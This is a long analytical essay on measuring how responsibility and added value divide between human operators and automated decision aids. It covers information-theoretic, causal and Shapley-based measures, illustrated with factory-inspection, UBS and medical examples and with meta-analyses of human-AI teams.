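Douer and Meyer don't use Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility because it is deterministic, it looks back at one known set of actions, and most people and machines don't act as pure substitutes for each other or as pure complements. Their objection about determinism is too strong, because Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over all the situations an agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the person who fired the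 bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10. A designer could average over future events in the same way.

The average wouldn't be very useful, though. Anyone with the final word, including the operator in the windowless room and the inspector with the coin, has a responsibility of 1 in every case, so their average is also 1. A designer can't compare two systems with a number that is 1 for both, which seems a better reason for rejecting the measure than determinism.

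The measure also needs a complete causal model of the case, and small choices in the model can change the score. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first. In a model that records only who threw, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2. In a model that also records whose rock hit, her responsibility is 1 if the analyst considers it possible for Billy, who is accurate, to throw and miss, and 1/2 otherwise.

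Chockler and Halpern's measure seems to match how people think about responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which members of a group counted triangles. The measure predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than a simple test of whether one person had changed the outcome, and better than how far off that person's count was.

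### Separating what the human and the aid both know

The inspector who ignores the light scores 77% rather than 100% because the inspector's information partly overlaps with the aid's. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a way to separate such overlap, called partial information decomposition. It divides the information two sources provide about a third variable into four parts. Each of the two sources may provide some unique information. Some information may be shared, meaning that either source alone would provide it. The rest is synergy, which is available only from both sources together.

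Synergy is the least familiar of these. Suppose an inspector rejects an item exactly when their own judgement disagrees with the light, and that the light's colours and the inspector's judgements are like two unrelated coin tosses. Neither alone helps to predict the rejections, but together they determine them completely. Douer and Meyer's score is 100% for this inspector, as if the light were irrelevant, even though the inspector couldn't apply the rule without it.

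Applied to the final action, with the light and the inspector's own evidence as the two sources, the decomposition breaks the numerator of the responsibility score into three parts:

H(Z|Y) = information unique to the human's evidence + synergy + variation that neither source explains

Douer and Meyer call all of this the unique human contribution. For the inspector with the coin, it consists entirely of the last part, variation that neither the light nor the rectangle explains. For the inspector with a d′ of 2.3 who ignores the light, 77% of the uncertainty about the action is unique to the inspector's judgement, 23% is shared, and nothing is unique to the light. For the perfect inspector, 55% is unique and 45% is shared. The responsibility score in effect counts the shared amounts as the aid's.

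To use this method, an analyst must record the human's own evidence, or at least the judgement they would have made without the aid, which ordinary logs don't contain. Researchers also disagree about how to define shared information, and their definitions can give different answers when the human combines both sources. The four parts still measure association, not causation. Like the score, the decomposition weighs frequencies rather than consequences, so it doesn't help with the reversal that happens once in a thousand cases.

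### Setting the light by hand

Suppose an experimenter disconnects the light from the aid and sets it to red or green at random, in the usual proportions, while the inspector keeps the same habits. The colour is now unrelated to the defects, so if the inspector still rejects more items under a red light, the light must be influencing the inspector.

Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani's *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2008) defines a measure of this kind, called information flow. It is the mutual information between a cause and an effect when somebody sets the cause from outside, so that a common source can't produce the connection. To compare it with Douer and Meyer's score, one can divide the flow from the light by the entropy of the action and subtract the result from 1. Ay and Polani don't propose this conversion, which is adapted for the factory example.

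| Inspector beside the accurate aid | Responsibility score | Human share when the light is set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the light | 0% | 0% |
| Rational, d′ = 1 | 12% | 24% |
| Rational, d′ = 2.3 | 47% | 90% |
| Ignores the light, d′ = 2.3 | 77% | 100% |
| Never wrong | 55% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 100% |

The most surprising case is the rational inspector with a d′ of 2.3, who depends on the light less than the rejection rates suggest. In ordinary work, this inspector rejects 87% of the items with a red light and 7% of those with a green one. If the colours were random, the figures would be 62% and 26%. Most of the original difference arose because items with a red light were defective more often, and the inspector could see that.

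On this measure, the limit in Proposition 2 is correct for the expert. As the inspector's d′ grows while the aid stays fixed, the light's influence disappears and the human share approaches 100%.

An analyst can sometimes calculate the result from existing data instead of running the experiment. The log must record which items were truly defective, and the inspector's errors must be unrelated to the aid's among items of the same kind. For each colour, the analyst finds how often the inspector rejects defective and intact items, then averages the two rates using the factory's overall mix of 40% defective and 60% intact items. For the 2022 students with the accurate aid, this gives a human share of 78%, compared with about 60% under Douer and Meyer's formula. A rational person in their place would have had 24%, so on this measure too the students kept much more than they should have.

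Where the truth is unknown, someone has to intervene, which may be unwise. A false alert at the dairy can ruin 2,000 litres of milk. Operators may also notice that the aid has become unreliable and stop trusting it, which changes the habits the experimenter wanted to measure.

Randomising the light can also fail to detect synergy. The odd inspector who rejects when light and judgement disagree would reject half of the items under either colour, so the flow from the light would be 0. In *Quantifying Causal Influences* (2013), Dominik Janzing and colleagues avoid this by cutting a single arrow in the causal diagram. They replace the value it carried with a random one from the same distribution, then measure how far the joint distribution of light, judgement and action departs from the original. The difference is 1 bit, the maximum, for the odd inspector and 0 for any inspector who ignores the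 light.

Neither measure would reveal that the inspector is flipping a coin, because changing the light doesn't affect the coin. To find that out, the experimenter would also have to change the rectangles and see that this makes no difference.

### Comparing the team with an alternative

None of these measures considers whether the decisions are any good. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, begin with a bad outcome and ask how much more likely one arrangement makes it than another. They describe the arrangement with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on the others and on chance. Blameworthiness is then

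δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome under a) − P(bad outcome under a′)}

where a is the arrangement in use and a′ is the one chosen for comparison. They allow a discount if a makes decisions more cheaply.

To test the factory inspector's contribution, let a be a line where the inspector decides and a′ one where the accurate aid decides alone. The bad outcome is a wrong decision. The coin-tosser is wrong in 50% of cases and the aid in 12.5%, so employing the coin-tosser has a blameworthiness of 0.375. Blameworthiness is 0 for both the inspector with a d′ of 2.3 who ignores the light and the perfect inspector. The perfect inspector scores 0 because the formula counts only harm. Swapping a and a′ shows the benefit, since removing the perfect inspector has a blameworthiness of 0.125.

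The analyst can also choose a different bad outcome, such as an explosion. If the operator's rare reversals prevent an explosion in one of every thousand cases, then removing that operator has a blameworthiness of 0.001. That still looks small, but it is a probability of explosion, so a manager can multiply it by the cost of an explosion. The discount doesn't account for that cost, because it concerns the resources used to make decisions, such as a doctor's time.

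Qi and colleagues also assign responsibility for individual errors in a system where an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They call an error avoidable if a person working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable if the person would have made the same mistake. They assign responsibility for avoidable errors to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for passing on cases. They assign responsibility for inevitable errors to the person if the AI passed the case on, and otherwise to the AI and the designer.

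Their test used a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as normal or showing pneumonia. A simple neural network played the AI and a stronger one, ResNet-18, played the doctor, so no human took part. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had passed only 2 of the inevitable ones to the "doctor". By their rules, the "doctor" is therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

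The other 83 inevitable errors don't fit easily into a causal account. The stronger network would have got them wrong too, so passing those cases on would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the AI for these errors may seem counterintuitive, and justify it by what a responsible AI ought to do. That may be a good standard, but it concerns duty rather than causation, and the blame for more than half of the errors depends on it.

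The figures for overall blameworthiness don't follow the definition closely either. In the X-ray study, Qi and colleagues use the fall in the F1-score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.896 to 0.831. In a second study, where GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading essays, they subtract the agreement with the correct grades (0.478) from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. This calculation doesn't include a comparison with two human graders, so it can't show how much harm the replacement did.

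A comparison with one alternative also doesn't show how to divide responsibility when several parties could have acted differently. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide it using the Shapley value. They calculate how much the probability of the outcome changes when each party commits to what it did, and average that change over all the orders in which the parties could commit. They assume that parties that haven't yet committed do their best to prevent the outcome.

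Their example has two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction, neither of which brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. Even if both had braked, there was a 0.12 chance that neither would stop and that they would crash, so only 0.88 is available to share out. If only the second had braked, the chance would have been 0.6, and if only the first had, 0.2. The first car's responsibility is therefore

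½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and the second car's is 0.24. The first has more because braking would have worked better for it.

If the factory inspector with the coin could read the rectangles with a d′ of 2.3 by trying, using those readings and the light well would reduce the error rate from 50% to about 7%. Changing only the light would not reduce it, because the coin determines the decision. So the whole attributable amount, about 0.43, belongs to the inspector and none to the aid. The inspector who judges carefully but ignores the light has about 0.06, the amount by which ignoring it raises the error rate. Unlike the comparison with the aid alone, this measure reflects a missed opportunity to do better.

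George and colleagues' FeAR measures responsibility among people and vehicles moving through a shared space. One party is responsible for another's path to the extent that its movement leaves the other fewer collision-free options than the movement people would normally expect of it. If two parties each block someone's way completely, both score 0, because either one alone would have blocked it anyway, although a companion figure shows that together they left that person no options. FeAR wouldn't transfer easily to decision aids. A red light leaves both of the inspector's buttons working, so by this measure even the most persuasive aid would bear no responsibility.

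### What each measure requires

| Measure | What the analyst needs | Coin-tosser | Ignores the light | Perfect inspector | Rare but vital reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | A causal model of the case | Still 1 | Repaired | Repaired | 1 for the reversal, whatever it is worth |
| Information decomposition | A log that includes the human's own evidence | Repaired | Overlap listed separately | Overlap listed separately | Not repaired |
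| Setting the light by hand | An experiment, or a log with the true states and unrelated errors | Only if the rectangles vary too | Repaired | Repaired | Not repaired |
| Qi and colleagues | A bad outcome and an alternative arrangement | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired by comparing both ways | Repaired if the outcome is the disaster |
| Mu and Najib | Everyone's options and the resulting probabilities | Repaired | Repaired | No errors to share out | Only if the operator fails to reverse |

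Douer and Meyer's score needs the least data of these measures, only a log of what the aid indicated and what the operator did. Adding two columns to that log would make most of the other calculations possible. One is the true state of each case, where it is known. The other is the operator's judgement before seeing the aid's indication, which an organisation could collect on a sample of cases by delaying the indication for a few seconds. The delay may change how operators work, since someone who has just committed to an answer might be slower to give it up.

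## Assessing a single past event, and decisions that unfold over time

After an accident, an inquiry usually has to explain a single event, which is one row of the log. The responsibility score can't do this, because entropy depends on how often different events occur across the log. With only one row, the formula divides zero by zero, as it did for the clerk who approved every application.

The inquiry can't use the long-run average either. In their 2023 paper on past events, Douer and Meyer use an example in which the system has a d′ of 2, the operator has a d′ of 1.5, and one case in five is a signal. The original formula gives a rational operator an average share of about 42%. That average includes both cases in which the operator could see hardly anything and cases in which the evidence was plain, so it doesn't show which kind the accident was.

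Some single events are easy to judge. If a car brakes on its own, the driver contributed nothing to the braking. Douer and Meyer therefore concentrate on events in which the human chose the action, and propose two measures: the human's share in the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the chosen action was.

### The human's share in the information

The first measure compares three beliefs about the case. The system-only belief, s, is the probability of a signal given only what the system reported. The human-only belief, h, uses only what the human observed. The combined belief, b, uses both, put together by Bayes' rule. If b is close to s, the human's observation added little, and if b is close to h, the system added little:

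Share = D(b, s) / (D(b, s) + D(b, h))

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. To calculate it, take the average of the two distributions, M, and compare its entropy with theirs:

D(P, Q) = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))

In Douer and Meyer's example, a correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. (The paper lists the payoff for a miss as +20, but its calculation uses −20.) With a criterion that suits these payoffs, the system raises the alarm for 69% of signals and 7% of noise. In this case it raises the alarm. The operator's own reading is −1.5, on a scale where noise averages 0 and signals average 1.5, so it is fairly low for noise and extremely low for a signal. The operator overrules the alarm and rejects the case as noise,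 but it is a signal, and the operator loses 20 points.

The alarm alone implies a 72% chance of a signal, the reading alone implies 1%, and together they imply 8%. The average of 8% and 72% is 40%, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The entropies of 8% and 72% are 0.402 and 0.855 bits, which average 0.629, so the distance between them is √(0.971 − 0.629), or about 0.58. The distance between 8% and 1% is about 0.16. The operator's share is therefore 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or 79% when calculated from the unrounded distances.

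The operator is the weaker detector but supplied most of the information, because this reading was so strong. Only about one alarm in 50 comes with a reading this low or lower. The next table uses the same formulas to show what the operator's share would have been with the same alarm but other readings. The last column gives the second measure, explained below.

| Operator's reading | Chance of a signal from the reading alone | With the alarm as well | Human share | How reasonable it is to reject |
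|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1% | 8% | 79% | 100% |
| 0 | 8% | 45% | 38% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 89% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 88% | 99% | 64% | 0% |

A reading of 0.75, halfway between the two averages, favours neither signal nor noise and would give a share of 0. Douer and Meyer point out that, as a result, the human's share for a fixed reading doesn't always rise with the human's ability. A reading of 1.5 is good evidence of a signal for an observer with a d′ of 1.5, but for one with a d′ of 3, whose signals average 3, it is exactly halfway between the averages and gives no evidence either way.

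The share also depends on how common signals are. If half of all cases were signals instead of one in five, the same alarm and the same reading would give the operator a 67% share instead of 79%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the distance is measured between probabilities, and the same evidence moves a probability less when that probability is already near 0 or 1.

A more serious limit is that the share doesn't depend on what the operator did. It would still be 79% if the operator had obeyed the alarm, or had rejected the case out of habit without thinking about the reading. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this by calling the measure normative, meaning that it describes how much the human's observation should have counted for someone who combined everything correctly. They also recommend reporting the two distances alongside the ratio, since a human can have a small share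 even when their own observation would almost have been enough.

### Whether the action was reasonable

The second measure does look at the action. It starts from the expected value of each option under the combined belief. With an 8% chance of a signal, the two options are worth:

- accepting the case as a signal: 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4
- rejecting it as noise: −0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

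Rejecting was clearly better. But Douer and Meyer don't want to call an action unreasonable whenever another was better by a hair, so they convert expected values into probabilities of choice with the softmax function, which economists use to model choices between options. It makes the probability of choosing an action proportional to e raised to the power of its expected value. The reasonableness of an action is its probability divided by that of the best action, which simplifies to

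Reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

The best action always gets 100%, and if two actions tie for best, both get 100%. In the example, rejecting gets 100%, even though it led to a loss. Accepting would have turned out well but would have got e^(−16), or about one in nine million.

The reasonableness score depends on the scale of the payoffs because the softmax puts them in an exponent. Douer and Meyer also describe a near tie, with slightly less able detectors, in which the softmax probabilities are 0.56 for accepting and 0.44 for rejecting, and they give rejecting a reasonableness of 78%. The expected payoffs of the two actions differ by about a quarter of a point. Multiplying every payoff by ten increases the difference to about two and a half points and lowers the reasonableness to about 9%, while dividing every payoff by ten raises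 it to about 98%. Neither change alters the decision itself, since the odds, the evidence and the relative cost of each error stay the same.

The payoffs in this worked example are ten times those of the laboratory factory. With the factory's own payoffs, accepting would have had a reasonableness of 20% instead of one in nine million.

Measuring costs in money doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on the unit. At the dairy, checking a doubtful alert cost about 748 shekels on average, and flushing cost about 11. If the analyst enters these costs in shekels, the reasonableness of checking is e^(−737), which is effectively zero. If the analyst enters them in thousands of shekels, it is e^(−0.737), or 48%.

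Douer and Meyer notice that their measure is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and attribute this to the exponential function. The size of the payoffs also matters, since the same function gives many intermediate values when the payoffs are small. To account for this, economists usually estimate a scale factor from the choices people make. An inquiry could estimate one from records of other operators, but then the standard would depend on how consistent those operators were. If they often chose the worse option, almost any choice would count as reasonable.

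A simpler remedy is to leave out the exponential and compare the combined belief with the break-even point, the probability at which both actions are worth the same. With these payoffs the break-even point is 40%, whatever unit the payoffs are in. The operator in the example had a belief of 8%, so rejecting was clearly right. In the near tie, the belief was between 40% and 41%, which is too close to call. In the second row of the table, where the belief is 45%, rejecting would still be correct more often than not, and the operator would have given up less than three points on average. A reasonableness of 7% makes that choice look absurd.

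*Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) includes a measure that does not use utilities. It bases responsibility for a past action on the risk the person took of not avoiding a bad outcome. If the bad outcome is a missed signal, the operator with a reading of −1.5 took a risk of 8%, and one who rejected with a reading of 0 took a risk of 45%. These figures are easy to explain to a layperson, but they leave out the harm from false alarms, so an operator who accepted every case as a signal would never take a risk by this measure.

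### Hindsight and the UBS warning

The main strength of Douer and Meyer's measures is that neither uses the outcome, because inquiries cover a very unrepresentative set of decisions. In the example, a perfectly rational operator would still miss about 26% of signals. Each of those misses could lead to an inquiry, even though the decision was fully reasonable. In their study of actors and observers, Douer and Meyer warn that managers and other outsiders may give too much weight to the user's contribution after something has gone wrong.

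Their real case is the Swiss bank UBS, which in the autumn of 2011 reported losses of over $2 billion from unauthorised trading by a director on one of its London trading teams. A later inquiry found that the bank's own risk and operations systems had issued a warning that nobody acted on. The chief executive and the co-heads of the global equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning and a loss follows, given that anti-fraud systems produce so many false alarms.

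They suggest how an inquiry could find out. It could calculate the employees' contribution from the system's rates of true and false alarms and the employees' ability to detect fraud without the system. With values for correct and incorrect actions, it could then judge whether ignoring the warning was reasonable. They don't carry out the calculation for UBS, so an invented example is needed to show what it would involve.

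Suppose one trading pattern in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the system flags 90% of the fraudulent patterns and 1% of the honest ones. About 0.9% of warnings are then correct. Suppose also that an investigation costs $10,000 and always stops the fraud in time, and that the employee has no other evidence. If an undetected fraud costs $1 million, ignoring a warning costs about $8,900 on average, so it is slightly better than investigating. If an undetected fraud costs $2 billion, ignoring a warning costs about $18 million on average and is indefensible.

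The verdict depends entirely on the size of the loss, which the investigators know and the employee didn't. Even if the formula leaves out the outcome, the analyst can let hindsight back in through the payoffs. But a bank should know that a rogue trader can occasionally lose billions, and even a small chance of such a loss would change the average. The investigators would have to work out the range of losses that a competent person at the bank could have foreseen, much as they would without a formula.

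It would also have to decide whose payoffs to use. Douer and Meyer use the values that the human attaches to each outcome. They also mention that bank employees worry about their supervisor's trust and their status and reputation when deciding how to handle an alert. An employee who expects trouble for every false alarm might therefore score 100% for ignoring a warning that the bank would have wanted investigated. It would make sense to calculate the measure with both the employee's payoffs and the bank's. If the two results differ, the bank's incentives are probably part of the cause.

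The operator's reading may be the hardest thing to establish. A log records that the alarm sounded, but usually only the operator knows what they saw, and after an accident they have good reason to remember strong evidence. In the table, rejecting is entirely reasonable at a reading of −1.5, but its reasonableness falls to 7% at a reading of 0. The 7% becomes 11% if the analyst rounds the system's alarm rates to two decimal places, as Douer and Meyer do.

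Douer and Meyer hope that their measures can help courts. Civil courts often treat whatever is more probable than not as certain, and award all the damages or none. Under the doctrine of comparative responsibility, a court instead divides the damages in proportion to what each party contributed. Using the first measure for this would be a mistake. The operator with the reading of −1.5 had a share of 79% and made the best possible decision, so charging them 79% of the damage would amount to punishing them for having good evidence. The second measure is closer to what a court wants to know about an individual, although it doesn't divide responsibility between the operator and the system.

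### When the evidence keeps changing

So far the operator has received one alarm and one reading, then made one decision. Many decisions take longer, and the evidence changes along the way. Suppose the same alarm sounds, and the operator then looks at a screen once a second. Each look happens to favour noise by two to one. Applying Douer and Meyer's first measure after each look gives:

| Looks since the alarm | Chance of a signal | Human share | Better action |
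|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 0% | Accept |
| 1 | 56% | 25% | Accept |
| 2 | 39% | 45% | Reject, barely |
| 3 | 24% | 60% | Reject |

An operator who has to act within a second should follow the alarm, while one who can wait three seconds should overrule it. An inquiry therefore needs to know when the operator had to decide as well as what they saw. It also has to allow for the harm that waiting can cause, which is not included in this table. If the signal is a missile, the third look may come too late. Douer and Meyer leave time to future work, and suggest extending the model to cover how fast information reaches people and how much they can handle.

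In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) developed a model for decisions whose parameters change over time, so the system doesn't have to be stationary. They base the model on causation strength, the degree to which one thing contributes to bringing about another. They first estimate how strongly the automation influences the human's decision, then derive the human's causal responsibility from that. This reverses the order of the original model, which starts with the final action.

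Their test case is a decision between two categories that develops over time. They found that automation has a major influence on the human only with certain combinations of human and automation detection sensitivity. The automation's sensitivity must be high, but however high it is, the automation is unlikely to sway a human whose own sensitivity is also high from their original position.

The static model can show why. In this calculation, a rational operator uses the system from the worked example, with a d′ of 2, and forms an opinion before hearing whether the alarm has sounded. The table shows the proportion of all alarms that would turn an opinion of "noise" into a decision to accept. The figures are calculated from Douer and Meyer's assumptions and are not results from Saad and Meyer's model.

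| Operator's d′ | Alarms that change the operator's mind | Average human share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 64% |
| 2 | 27% | 55% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 3% |

The alarm is equally good in every row. A very able operator can usually tell without it whether the case is a signal, so the alarm either confirms their opinion or isn't strong enough to change it. A poor operator has so little information of their own that the alarm usually determines their decision.

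### The responsibility cliff

In the same table, if fatigue during a long shift halves an operator's d′ from 2 to 1, the human share falls from 55% to 20%, even though the equipment and rules stay the same. Saad and Meyer found similar sensitivity in their own model. The automation's influence, and with it the human's responsibility, can change sharply when fatigue or another factor alters the human's ability to detect signals. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff" and argue that designers and regulators should take it into account. A regulator who tested only rested operators would misjudge the human share late in a shift.

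The fall from 55% to 20% depends on an assumption that tired people may not meet. It requires the operator to notice the fatigue and rely more on the system. Suppose that the operator's readings scatter twice as widely as before, but the operator doesn't realise this and keeps the same cutoffs. The original formula then gives a very different result:

| Operator | Average human share | Wrong decisions |
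|---|---|---|
| Rested, d′ = 2 | 55% | 7% |
| Tired, d′ = 1, adjusts to it | 20% | 11% |
| Tired, d′ = 1, doesn't notice | 84% | 20% |

The measured share of responsibility rises rather than falling sharply for the operator who doesn't notice their own tiredness, because the formula attributes the extra randomness in their choices to the human, as it did with the coin tosses. This operator also makes many more errors than the alarm alone, which is wrong about 12% of the time. This may be the more realistic of the two tired operators, since the students in the inspection experiments gave a good aid too little weight even when rested. That remains a guess, because no study here has measured people's shares before and after a tiring shift.

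Saad and Meyer's approach can be applied without first finding a stable period, but it still needs the detection sensitivities of the human and the automation as inputs. The sensitivity (d′) of a control-room operator at four in the morning is unknown, and a single event contains too few decisions to estimate it. An employer could mix cases with known answers into the work throughout the shift to track how the operator's ability changes. Saad and Meyer present their model as a basis for studying more complex events in which the abilities of both the human and the automation change.

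### Chains of decisions

Events that unfold over time often involve several decisions, by several people or machines, each affecting the next. Someone who silences an alarm early in a shift may cause harm hours later, partly because the plant keeps heating up and partly because a colleague sees no alarm and relaxes. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate these two effects. They take a past sequence of events, work out how the result would have differed if one party had acted differently at one step, and divide that difference between the later behaviour of the parties and changes in the environment. For an inquiry, this has an advantage over Douer and Meyer's two measures, which don't follow the effects of a decision.

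In *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, Mu and Oren (2026) analyze such chains with a probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a party can bring about over time and with what probability. They use it to distinguish several types of causal responsibility and to measure how much of each a party has.

Both methods need a model of how each step leads to the next. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* gives a way to measure how a person's influence shrinks as an event proceeds. At each point in a tree of decisions, influence is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of the outcome that the person's available strategies can produce. Suppose a driver has to take over from a self-driving car approaching a junction. Two seconds before the junction, the driver can reduce the chance of a crash from 95% to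 5%. With one second left, they can reduce it only to 70%. The driver's influence falls from 0.90 to 0.25 in that second. If the car gives its warning one second before the junction, the driver never has an influence of 0.90, however attentive they are.

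## What happens to the human share as the machine improves

The driver approaching the junction loses most of their influence in one second, but operators can also lose it gradually over years as the machine improves. In the imaginary factory, switching from an aid with a d′ of 1 to one with a d′ of 2.3 cuts a rational inspector's share from 69% to 12%. Whether this drop matters depends on how much the inspector was improving the results, which we can calculate from the payoffs.

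### What the inspector is worth

An inspector with a d′ of 1 who works alone judges 69% of items of either kind correctly. With the factory's payoffs (1 for a correct decision, −1 for a false rejection, −2 for a missed defect) and 40% of items defective, the average is

0.4 × (0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 2) + 0.6 × (0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 1) = 0.26 points per item

The next table repeats the calculation for steadily better aids. Each aid first decides alone and then advises the same inspector, who uses the advice as well as possible. Douer and Meyer published the 69% and 12% shares, and the other figures are new calculations from their set-up.

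| Aid's d′ | Aid alone, per item | Aid and inspector, per item | Added by the inspector per 1,000 items | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 122 points | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 49 points | 42% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 16 points | 21% |
| 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 7 points | 12% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Less than 1 point | 2% |

As the aid improves, the inspector's added value falls much faster than the human share of responsibility. When the aid's d′ rises from 1 to 2.3, the share falls to about a sixth and the added value to about a seventeenth. With the better aid, the inspector overrules the light 156 times in 10,000 items, and is right about 93 times and wrong about 63. All 156 count towards the share, but the mistakes cancel most of the gain from the correct decisions.

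The share can also rank inspectors in the wrong order. An inspector with a d′ of 2.3 and an equally good aid has a share of 47% and adds 138 points per 1,000 items. The weak inspector with the weak aid has a larger share, 69%, but adds only 122 points.

For real operators, a larger share can mean a worse result. In Douer and Meyer's first two experiments, the weak students with the strong aid took a share of about 45%. Their effective sensitivity of 2.0 gives about 0.62 points per item, whereas letting the aid decide alone would have earned 0.70. The 2022 students did worse, at about 0.53, although this was twice what they could have earned without the aid.

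### Choices that tell a manager nothing new

Suppose a manager in the 2022 experiment could see both the light and the student's choice before deciding whether to accept or reject an item. When the light was red but the student accepted the item, the item was defective about 65% of the time. When the light was green but the student rejected the item, it was defective about 22% of the time. With these payoffs, rejecting is better whenever the chance of a defect is above 40%, so the manager should follow the light in both cases.

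On average, then, the students' choices added nothing the manager could use, though their measured share was 49%. This calculation uses the group's average rates, so some individual students may have done better.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turn this kind of comparison into a general measure. They ask how much a rational decision-maker could earn from the AI's output alone, and how much more from the AI's output and the human's decision together:

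Value added by the human = R(AI and human) − R(AI)

R is the highest average payoff possible with the information in brackets. By this measure, the weak inspector's own reading of the rectangle adds 0.007 points per item to the strong aid, and the 2022 students' average choices add 0. A coin toss also adds 0, despite its perfect responsibility score. Calculating the measure requires the true state of each case and a payoff for every outcome. The result shows how much an ideal user could gain from the information, and real users may gain less.

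Guo and colleagues applied this method to chest X-rays, comparing five AI models with radiologists' written reports. They used blood tests for heart problems as the correct answers, so that neither the models nor the radiologists defined them. The reports and each model added information to each other. For these X-rays, at least, the radiologists still knew or noticed something that the models had missed.

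The second case was detecting deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated by AI. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. People who had seen the AI's prediction reached only about 30%, so they failed to use more than half of the information value in the predictions.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give people an AI that uses different information from theirs. They asked 421 people to guess house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs that were almost equally accurate. One used two features people couldn't interpret, and the other used only features people understood. The first AI reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0. When the screen also highlighted where the AI had information people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.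 People apparently benefit more from a machine's extra information when they can see where it has some.

### Human–AI teams across many experiments

The students did better with the aid than they could have done alone, but worse than the aid would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in AI research more generally, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

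Humans and AI together outperformed humans alone by 0.46 when the humans were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

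Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That may be true, but there is a simpler explanation. If everyone tends to give the machine too little weight, people who are better than the machine lose little, while the rest lose a lot. In the factory example, an inspector with a d′ of 2.3 who ignores a weak aid earns 0.70 points per item instead of the best possible 0.73. A weak inspector who ignores a strong aid earns 0.26 instead of 0.71.

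Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their earlier review, using a system of AI agents that finds new papers, reads them and extracts the results. *AutoAnalysis* reports 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. Combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35.

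The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Removing the outliers reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the data may contain extraction errors. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the AI systems were probably a generation or more behind current ones. Still, stronger machines are unlikely to have reversed the pattern, because combinations in the 2024 review did worst when the AI outperformed the humans.

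### Doctors working with AI

Medical trials mostly show how much AI adds to doctors' performance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries made 736 decisions, each once before and once after seeing a sourced answer from an AI assistant, CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

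Those numbers are good evidence for giving the physicians CORA, but measuring what the physicians added would require comparing their results with CORA's accuracy on its own. A hospital needs that comparison to decide whether a doctor should review every answer, and so does anyone who wants to know whether the doctor's share was worth having.

Radiologists gained far less in another study. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analysed 8,500 observations and found that accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the more accurate ones improved less. The factory calculation predicts this, since a good inspector gains little from an aid. It may also be harder to improve on 90% than on 71%.

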